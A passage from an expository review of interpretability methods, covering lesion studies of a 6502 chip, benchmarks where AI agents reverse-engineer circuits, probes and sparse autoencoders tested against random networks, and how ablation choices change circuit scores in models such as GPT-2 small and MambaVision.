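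Benster noted in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that chips tend either to run or to crash, whereas damage to a brain often changes behaviour slightly. In the zebrafish experiments he described, destroying small groups of neurons altered how vigorously or how often the fish swam. This difference matters for lesion experiments because such changes are more informative than a game failing to start, although they still do not reveal what the neurons were computing.

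A chip also runs software that is separate from its circuitry, and a brain may not. This is probably the best argument against applying the lesion result to neural networks. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the program, so no one should expect to find it in the processor. A trained network has no separate program. It stores what it has learned in its weights, and it could well contain parts that serve only one behaviour. The 6502 study gives no reason to think such parts don't exist, but it does raise doubt that a lesion can identify them, because a general-purpose transistor produced the same result as a specialised one would have.

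Starting a game is also a poor behaviour to test, as Jonas and Kording conceded. It involves a huge number of different operations, and a failure in any of them can look the same from outside. They wrote that the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had isolated a single function, for instance by making the processor perform the same arithmetic operation at every step. A researcher could then compare a program that only adds with one that only moves numbers around. Transistors whose removal stopped only the first program would be good candidates for parts of the adder or the circuitry that serves it. Jonas and Kording defended their choice of games on the grounds that neuroscientists cannot make a brain perform only one operation either. That is a fair criticism of neuroscience, but it means the study tested lesions together with an uninformative task.

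The slides for a talk on the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, suggest possible remedies for the methods: targeted instructions for the lesions, many more programs for the tuning curves, and far more varied states for matrix factorisation. For rhythms and Granger causality, the entry is "No idea!"

A deeper criticism, made in *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), is that Jonas and Kording had plenty of data but no prior theory of which structures in the chip play which computational roles. Jonas and Kording had said much the same in their discussion, writing that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Benster sketched how such a search might go. A researcher would set the voltages on a single transistor and measure its output, then do the same for a handful of transistors that form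 a logic gate, and then for a whole adder. From these inputs and outputs, she could work out what each module does.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give similar advice for neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They recommend stating the operation that a component is supposed to perform, then deriving what an intervention should change, where and when, and what it should leave alone. For example, someone who thinks a group of transistors is an adder can predict that forcing one carry signal on will raise the result by a particular amount in particular cases, a prediction that finding that the game crashes would not test.

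The criticism is right about the chip. The wiring diagram contained enough information to identify the chip's parts, since engineers already have software that finds registers and arithmetic blocks in unlabelled diagrams. But the people who wrote that software knew what registers and adders look like. Benster noted that nobody has an equivalent list of modules for the brain, and the same is true of most trained networks. Jonas and Kording thought that guessing a model and testing it would eventually work if the brain is simple, but might never work otherwise.

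They also relied on judgement when they concluded that the methods fell short of a satisfying understanding, since they set no score that a method had to reach. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the study as evidence that the field needs a formal definition of success, and proposes one based on interventions.

### AI agents that reverse-engineer circuits

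Two benchmarks from November 2026 do set exact pass marks. Both require AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) to work out unfamiliar digital circuits. The agents form hypotheses and design experiments as they go, which Jonas and Kording's analyses did not involve.

Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChiProgramBench*, gave agents 18 simulated circuits that they could operate only through the pins. An agent sends signals in, reads the signals that come out, and finally submits a circuit of its own made of standard logic cells. Hidden test cases then compare the submission with the original. A case passes only if every output bit that the test compares is right at every prescribed moment, and the submission passes in full only if every case does. The researchers also compute a functional score,

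*F* = Σ *N*ᵢ*π*ᵢ / Σ *N*ᵢ,

where *N*ᵢ is the length of case *i* in clock cycles and *π*ᵢ is 1 if the whole case passes and 0 if it does not.

In one successful case, a hypothesis helped OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra work out a circuit whose purpose it hadn't been told. The agent noticed that the circuit stored numbers in pairs, which suggested complex numbers, and that a constant input produced one non-zero result for every 1,024 samples. Both observations fit a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The agent then ran experiments to find the rounding rule and what the circuit did when the input paused, and its version passed all 101 hidden cases. Gou and colleagues caution that agents may remember some of these designs, which are public.

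Only 58 of 432 attempts passed every case. Another 16 fell short of that but had a functional score above 99 per cent. A submission can score highly despite serious mistakes because long, routine cases count for more than short, unusual ones. On a circuit for network traffic, all four of GPT-6-Astra's submissions scored above 99 per cent, yet each failed two cases involving ARP, the protocol that devices use to find one another's hardware addresses on a local network. In one attempt, the agent had run 26 experiments of its own without finding a mismatch. To expose the error, it needed an experiment for which two possible accounts of the circuit predicted different outputs, rather than more tests of the same ordinary traffic.

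A full pass does not prove that two circuits behave identically, because the hidden tests are finite. It is even weaker evidence that they work the same way inside. The rules allow agents to use different logic and store information differently, and the median passing circuit had 1.22 times the area of the original. ChiProgramBench therefore measures whether an agent has recovered the behaviour, but not whether it has recovered the mechanism.

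*HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to get closer to the mechanism. In most of its tasks, the agent receives the circuit's layout or its netlist, a list of its cells and the connections between them. A copied netlist behaves exactly like the original, as the 6502 simulator does, but copying it takes no understanding, so every task must give a score of zero to an agent that returns the netlist unchanged.

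To pass a task in HWRE-Bench, an agent must pass every hidden check, and the checks differ between tasks. In a repair task, the agent has to fix all eight faults in a circuit. In a driver task, it has to write software that operates an undocumented device correctly in all 30 hidden scenarios. In an audit task, it receives a specification and a circuit with eight planted faults. It must write a test program that accepts the correct design and rejects every faulty version and, for each fault, a separate demonstration that exposes only that fault.

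An agent can pass such a task without studying the circuit's structure. Zhou and colleagues ran the audit task with two sets of instructions for the same circuit and the same faults. Under the earlier instructions, GPT-6.1-sol, another OpenAI model, used 33 per cent of its actions to analyse the netlist. The later instructions were shorter, described the circuit as a black box and asked for a working reference model. Under these, the share fell to 2 per cent, because the agent mostly wrote its own reference model from the specification and compared the circuit's outputs with it.

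It passed six of nine valid runs under the earlier instructions and three of five under the later ones. These are too few runs to show that the two approaches work equally well, but they do show that an agent can pass while barely looking at how the circuit is built. Zhou and colleagues therefore favour tasks that require structural knowledge, such as producing a version of the design for settings that none of the supplied examples use.

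## Patterns in activity that the computation does not use

Some transistors in the 6502 switched in step with the brightness of the screen but had no part in setting it. Neural networks can contain similar by-products, which are harder to recognise because nobody has a design to check them against. To find meaning in recorded activations, interpretability researchers mainly train a small classifier to predict a property from them, label a component by the inputs that activate it most, or break the activations down into simpler features. Each method can show that a researcher can extract some information from the activations, but not that the network uses it, because the researcher never changes an activation to see what effect that has.

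### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property of the text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews. She runs the model on reviews that people have marked as positive or negative and records the layer's activations *x* for each one. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

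P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

is high for the positive reviews and low for the negative ones. Only *w* and *b* change during this training, and the language model stays as it was. If the probe also classifies new reviews well, the layer carries information about sentiment in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

But the probe may have inferred much of the sentiment itself. If the layer only records which words the review contains, the probe can learn to count words that suggest sentiment, such as "dreadful" and "superb", even if no part of the language model ever does. The researcher can't tell from the probe's accuracy alone whether the model worked out the sentiment or just passed on the words.

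In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave random weights to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, so it had learned nothing. They then ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations still correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of sentences the probe had not been trained on better than chance.

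The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The scan divided the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

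The comparison slightly understates the probe's result. The salmon's result was noise, so a second scan would probably not have repeated it. The probe worked on new sentences because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the activations did contain information about sentiment. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed that information. Méloux and colleagues likewise say that the problem in interpretability is more fundamental than a missing statistical correction.

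### Random networks as a null model

For the simplest cases, Méloux and colleagues propose a test against a null model, a stand-in that keeps the network's architecture but lacks the computation in question. The usual choice is the same network with random weights. The researcher applies her method to the real network and to *B* null models, gives each result a score such as the probe's accuracy, and calculates

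*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well.

They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 random versions of the network for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small open model. Here the random versions kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), and only the layers after them were random. The embeddings already held some geographical information, and the trained model clearly improved on the random versions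 only in its final layers.

With 20 random networks as null models, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 5 per cent. If even one of them ties with the trained network, the result misses the usual threshold. The failure on sentiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about it, especially as BERT's lead over the random networks grew in the later layers.

Passing the test shows only that training produced the pattern, which may still be a by-product that the computation does not use. A layer could learn to represent a city's location because that helps to predict the next word, or because nearby places tend to appear in similar texts and so end up with similar activations. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar".

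Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate from data, like an average or a slope. The researcher has to state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how she will measure its errors. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. If a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that don't matter, the problem is identifiable. If several tie, more data of the same kind will not separate them, and the researcher should report that uncertainty.

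The framework describes the problem with probes well. A probe can only be used to answer questions of the form "given these activations, what is the sentiment?", and the answers can all be the same whether a network uses its information about sentiment or merely carries it. Questions about what happens after an intervention could distinguish the two cases. But the researcher has to choose the questions, so the framework can show that a set of questions is too weak but not which stronger set to use.

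### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A probe detects only what the researcher thought to look for. Researchers can avoid guessing in advance by running the network on a large body of text, collecting the passages on which a component is most active and looking for what they have in common. This is risky because many descriptions fit a handful of extreme cases. Méloux and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who described an "interpretability illusion" in which single neurons in BERT seemed to encode a concept when they did not.

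One proposed reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

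where the directions *d* form a fixed dictionary and each *z* is the strength of one feature on this input. The dictionary usually has many times more entries than *x* has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features at once. Neither refers to anything the network does with *x* afterwards, so an SAE can score perfectly on this objective with features that no later layer takes in.

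An SAE can have tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers use language models to label each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. To check a label, researchers give a language model the label and some text, and the model predicts where the feature is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

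Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model, on the model before training, and on versions with weights redrawn at random with the same mean and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of its token embeddings, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, label and score them.

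In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model. Some of the labels from random networks seem to describe a concept when the feature has only picked out a token. One begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", but the feature's top three examples all contain the word "trainers", and in one of them it means running shoes. Another label concerns people or entities "having authority over something", but its examples are about Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

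A random network can contain such features because it treats each word consistently. If the input is a sparse mixture *x* = *Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is the same mixture in new directions, and an SAE can find those directions too. The control has no consistent vector for each word, so an SAE has little to find. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggested that random networks may preserve sparse structure through these steps or even add to it, but did not settle which effect matters more.

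Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, whereas most features in the random ones continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The largest trained model also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels. The average interpretability score did not show these differences.

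Other researchers mostly accepted the result but disputed what it implied. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter said that some specialists considered the findings valid but partly due to the labelling procedure. The commenter was also unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They reply that useful concepts in language tend to be rare, like the features an SAE looks for, whereas useful concepts in chess may not be. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*,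 and the newer title more precisely identifies the metrics as the problem.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This limit allows considerable movement, since a direction of length 1 can gain a component of length 0.6 at right angles to where it started. This version had an interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. When they froze the directions completely, the SAE accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary one. At one setting, probes that used a single feature still did equally well with frozen and learned directions, at 70 per cent accuracy. With tens of thousands of features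 to choose from, one will probably match the property being probed by chance.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Each artificial activation was a mixture of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some much more common than others. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, uses a fixed number of features for every input and recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found almost all of them, while the other three designs found almost none.

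In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that TopK's success is fragile. In another artificial test they describe, raising the number of features allowed per input from 20 to 50 cut TopK's recovery from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent.

Lamsiyah and colleagues judge the evidence separately for each kind of claim. For claims about what a feature means, they rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, and moderately supported if it predicts the feature's activity on new text, including text where the feature should be inactive. Strong support also requires tests on difficult near misses. For claims about the feature's role in the network, they count features being active together as weak evidence, and even a targeted intervention with the predicted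 effect as only moderate evidence. By these standards, a good interpretability score supports the label but provides very little evidence about the role. They also allow that a feature can be useful for prediction or control when the account of its role is wrong.

### Unused values in a computer program

In an ordinary computer program, one can check directly whether anything uses a value. *Real Computation or Merely Naming* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent system that surrounds a language model with 25 software modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as theory of mind and causal reasoning. AI agents traced each module's code to find what it computed and whether the result could affect what the system did or returned.

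None of the 25 modules influenced what the program did next. In 18, the computed value never reached the output. Four others supplied only decorative text or data that nothing acted on. Two did some work, but the program discarded the result or replaced it with a false report of success. The last called the language model, but computed seven intermediate results that nothing read.

The module named after global workspace theory, which holds that mental contents compete for a place in a shared workspace, gave the same "consciousness score" of 0.3867 for 200 different contents. Another module, the nine-state controller, better illustrates the problem with probes. Its classifier learned to recognise the nine states with perfect accuracy, but the controller discarded the state it computed for each example. A researcher who recorded only the classifier would have found an excellent representation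 of the state and could easily have assumed that the controller used it.

Chen and colleagues backed up the code reading with experiments on 11 of the modules and one from a second system. They registered 61 criteria before collecting the data, of which 53 were met, five failed, and three were unclear or only partly settled. Altering the discarded calculations in the nine-state controller left its output identical to the last bit. When they connected those calculations properly, the controller's error on a task suited to it fell by 52 per cent, so the mechanism could work once something used it. The count of 18 is less certain than the experimental results, because it depends on the AI agents' reading of the code and nobody measured how consistently they judged it. Fourteen modules had no experiment, but Chen and colleagues archived the line numbers behind each verdict, so others can check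 the verdicts.

The "holographic memory" module affected other modules even though none of them read anything it stored. Each time it encoded something, it reset the random-number generator they shared, so deleting the module would change how they behaved.

Chen and colleagues could follow values in this way because a value in program code has a name, and a reader can search for every line that mentions it. Researchers can't simply repeat this search in a transformer, because each layer takes in the whole residual stream, which connects every pattern in the stream to everything after it. The weights show how strongly a later component could respond to a direction, but the response is rarely exactly zero, and a weak connection may or may not matter.

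### When a pattern counts as used

The neuroscientists Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, distinguish information that a system merely encodes from information that it uses. As an illustration, they fitted two statistical models that predicted activity in a face-responsive part of the human brain from the same layer of an image-recognition network. The models predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each model, they then disabled the 1 per cent of the network's units on which it relied most, and measured how much accuracy the network lost on each of 1,000 categories of object. The two patterns of loss had a correlation of only 0.149, which showed that the models relied on units with very different effects on the network's performance.

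A network uses a pattern if the pattern carries the relevant information, later components respond to it, and changing only the pattern changes what those components do. A researcher can establish through observation that the pattern carries the information if they test on new inputs and compare the result with a suitable null model.

Observation gives only partial evidence that later components respond to a pattern. A researcher may find that a later attention head becomes active whenever the pattern appears, and that the head's weights would let the pattern affect it. But the pattern and the head's activity could both depend on the same word in the input, with information about that word reaching the head by another path.

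The pattern normally changes only when the input does, and a new input changes many other activations at the same time. Observation therefore cannot show what happens when the pattern alone changes. To find out, a researcher has to overwrite the pattern while holding those other activations fixed.

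## Removing parts of a neural network

The bluntest way to overwrite an activation is to ablate a whole component. The later layers still need values in place of the component's output, and the researcher's choice of values affects what the experiment can show.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a component outputs 11 when a sentence repeats a name and 9 when it doesn't, and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. The next component subtracts 10, which normally leaves +1 or −1. A researcher runs a sentence with a repeated name and ablates the first component.

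In zero ablation, she sets the output to 0. The next component now works with −10, ten times the size of any value it normally gets, and its response may have nothing to do with repeated names. The experiment shows the effect of removing everything the component contributes, including the constant 10 that the next component relies on. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 small and suggested that this kind of reliance might be why.

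In mean ablation, she runs the network on a reference set of sentences, averages the component's outputs, and substitutes that average for the component's output. The average here is 10, so the next component works with 0. The experiment shows what happens if the component keeps its usual level but stops responding to the input. The average preserves anything that is constant across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because their test sentences all repeat a name and averaging over those would have preserved that fact. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar constant.

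In resample ablation, she runs the network on another sentence chosen at random and inserts the component's output from that run. The next component still receives +1 or −1, but the value comes from the wrong sentence. The experiment shows what happens if the component passes on normal but irrelevant information. Half of the replacements in this example change nothing, so she has to average over many.

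These differences can decide which parts belong to a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with a tiny transformer whose workings were known because it had been compiled from a written program. At each position, the program outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". The transformer uses one of its connections only to get each character's position in the text. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the same connection seem essential.

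An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but the study compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, which none of them fully recovered. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and compared the results of all three with the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three methods recovered it perfectly. Neither circuit is wrong, and the choice between them depends on whether a researcher counts working out the positions as part of the task.

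### Scoring a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how well the rest performs. If *F* stands for performance, then

circuit score = [*F*(circuit) − *F*(empty)] / [*F*(full) − *F*(empty)],

where the empty circuit is the network with every candidate component ablated. Suppose a network answers two-choice questions with 95 per cent accuracy, the circuit alone manages 80 per cent, and the empty circuit guesses and gets 50 per cent. The score is 30/45, or 67 per cent. Without the baseline, the circuit would score 80/95, or 84 per cent, and even the empty circuit would score 53 per cent.

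Wang and colleagues used no baseline for their score of 87 per cent. A baseline would probably change it little, because a model with no information about the names should give them similar logits, so the difference would be near 0.

A circuit can score 100 per cent and still omit half of the mechanism. In the box with a battery *p* and two wires *a* and *b* to the bell, the circuit {*p*, *a*} rings the bell as well as the whole box does. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Write *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit and *C*∖*K* for the circuit without a set of components *K*. For every *K* inside the circuit, the gap

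|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

should be small. The circuit {*p*, *a*} fails when *K* is {*a*}, because the circuit falls silent while the full box still rings through *b*.

Their minimality test looks for unnecessary parts. For every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other components for which

|*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)|

is large. In the circuit {*p*, *a*, *b*}, removing *a* alone makes no difference, but removing it after *b* silences the bell, so *a* earns its place. A loose screw never would.

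A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team tested completeness on a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random sets of heads or one of the seven groups. But when they built up sets one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference (the match with the circuit score is a coincidence). The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test. The sets that produced these wide gaps mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not interpret most of them. The circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Each head needed to change the logit difference by only 1 per cent of the full model's for some choice of *K*.

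The team also tried a smaller circuit with half as many heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers among others. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's fell short by 0.46, so the smaller circuit looked better on this score alone. But it was clearly incomplete, because removing random sets or whole groups of heads harmed it much more than it harmed the full model. When the team searched for the removals that produced the widest gap between circuit and model, the gaps were similarly large for both circuits.

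### How far the score moves

Two years later, Miller and colleagues examined whether the 87 per cent would hold under small changes in method. They listed six choices that a researcher makes when ablating around a circuit, such as the replacement value and the token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score for the indirect-object circuit, as did ablating every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Averaging over more reference sentences raised the score, and ablating individual connections between components instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median score on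 that test was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The score even depended on whether researchers averaged across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, a few of which had scores of tens of thousands of per cent.

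Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the task from the ablation method. This is convincing for the choice between zero and resample ablation, which measure different things. It is less convincing for the order of averaging or the number of reference sentences. Changing these does not change what anyone would call the task, so a score that depends on them is fragile.

### Ablating the wrong thing

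A researcher also has to make sure that her code removes the component she names. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked an existing program for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove the head it named.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them into the vector added to the residual stream. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's vector before the mixing. The program that Huang checked instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the mixed result. Suppose two heads output 2 and 3, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Removing the first head should leave 3 and −3. Zeroing the first slot of the mixed result leaves 0 and −1, which removes only part of each head's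 contribution.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, using a copying task in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The heads' effects under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and no head ranked among the five most important under both. The faulty version is easy to write because it attaches to the output of the whole attention block, which is the obvious place to intervene.

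The corrected version gave much more stable results. Huang ranked the heads on 100 examples, then measured the effects of the top five on another 100. Huang used the log-probability of the right word because accuracy was already 99.5 per cent and might not have shown a drop in confidence that left the answer unchanged. Ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on average. A fall of that size cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

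For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random groups of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Huang also drew 1,000 groups that excluded the chosen five but had the same number of heads from each layer. Their average effect was 0.051 nats. No group of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The five heads therefore matter for the copying task.

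It is much less clear that the chosen heads matter for copying in particular. Huang also ablated them while the model did simple addition, and subtracted that damage from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so about two thirds of the effect appeared on addition as well. Random groups of heads produced a difference at least as large often enough to give *p* = 0.078. Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with *p* = 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the chosen heads passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats and *p* = 0.001, so the failure may be peculiar to GPT-2 small.

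Addition was also a poor comparison task, because GPT-2 small got none of the additions right. The damage to addition was only a further fall in the probability of correct answers that the model never gave. Huang used only zero ablation, so unfamiliar values in the residual stream may have caused some of the damage to both tasks.

Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder, where each rung requires more evidence than the one below. The right-hand column shows what each rung claims about a head and the copying task.

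| Rung | What the researcher has established |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's activity varies with the behaviour |
| Decodability | A probe can predict the right word from the head's output |
| Intervention effect | Ablating the head harms copying |
| Specific causal contribution | Ablating the head harms copying more than other tasks |
| Mechanistic role | The head performs a stated operation that the copying depends on |

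Huang places the GPT-2 heads on the third rung because removing them has a larger effect than removing the matched controls, but does not claim to know what the heads compute. Finding that out would take other experiments, such as activation patching or tests of how each head's output depends on its input.

### Circuits against tasks

Testing on only one comparison task gives weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends a grid of circuits against tasks, which gives stronger evidence. In the following invented example, each number is the percentage of performance lost.

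| Ablated circuit | Indirect objects | Comparing numbers | Copying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Number circuit | 4 | 55 | 8 |
| Copying circuit | 50 | 45 | 58 |

A researcher can summarise each row by dividing the damage to the circuit's own task by the average damage to the other tasks. This ratio is 60/7.5, or 8, for the indirect-object circuit and 58/47.5, or about 1.2, for the copying circuit. If she had tested the copying circuit on copying alone, she would have seen a loss of 58 per cent and probably thought the name fitted. In the indirect-object column, performance drops when she ablates either that task's own circuit or the copying circuit, so the task may depend on part of the copying circuit.

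The guide recommends comparing every reported score with that of a random set of components of the same size. It also warns that testing a circuit against a very different task makes it look more specific than it is. For example, ablating the indirect-object circuit will probably not impair number comparison, because the two tasks have little in common. A harder and more useful test would be whether the model can still keep track of who is who in a sentence without an indirect object.

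Even a perfect grid reaches only the fourth rung of Huang's ladder. It connects circuits with tasks but does not show what any head in those circuits does.

### Damage from any disturbance of the same size

Random heads are an imperfect control because their outputs may be smaller than those of the heads being studied. Zeroing a head with a larger output disturbs the residual stream more, regardless of what that output represents. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a control that holds constant both the size and the location of the disturbance.

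MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state. When Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output *x* with its mean *x̄*, they in effect added *x̄* − *x* to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the numbers in *x̄* − *x* and added the result at the same place. The shuffled version is exactly as large, but its direction no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. They defined the content effect as

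*C* = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation,

so *C* is positive when losing the block's own content does extra harm.

They tested every block on 50,000 images. In the smallest model, ablating the first attention block of the third stage reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. The shuffled disturbances reduced it by about 1.3 points on average, so the drop is no reason to think that the block's content mattered, even though the block would rank as the most important in an ordinary analysis. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to 0.016. For only one block did ablation reduce accuracy significantly more than the shuffled disturbances did, by 0.19 points.

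The same test did show content effects in two classifiers that have attention blocks but no Mamba blocks. Real ablations were up to 4.2 points worse than their shuffled versions in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point worse in Swin-T. Shuffling can be too harsh, because it moves large values into places that normally hold small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision, which left each number in place but flipped the signs of about half, and got much the same result.

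Removing a single block of MambaVision also does little damage of any kind, which limits how large the block's content effect can be. In the smallest model, ablating one block lowers the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to the damage, the content effects in that model are about as large as Swin-T's (0.20 against 0.24), though far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. The blocks therefore do have some content. Their single-block ablation scores mostly reflect how sensitive the network is at each position, so they are a poor guide to what the blocks compute.

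Kousar and Zia found that the blocks' content mattered when they removed blocks together. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled disturbances that kept the alignment between the blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points. Across three model sizes, removing all the blocks of one type lowered performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate drops. Every Mamba block in a MambaVision stage comes before every attention block, so the experiment cannot establish whether attention blocks matter more because of their type or their position. It does show that blocks can make a large joint contribution even when removing any one of them does almost no harm.

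### When removal seems to do nothing

When a block or head is removed, others can compensate for the loss and so hide its contribution. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do this, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell after resample ablation with outputs from 15 other prompts.

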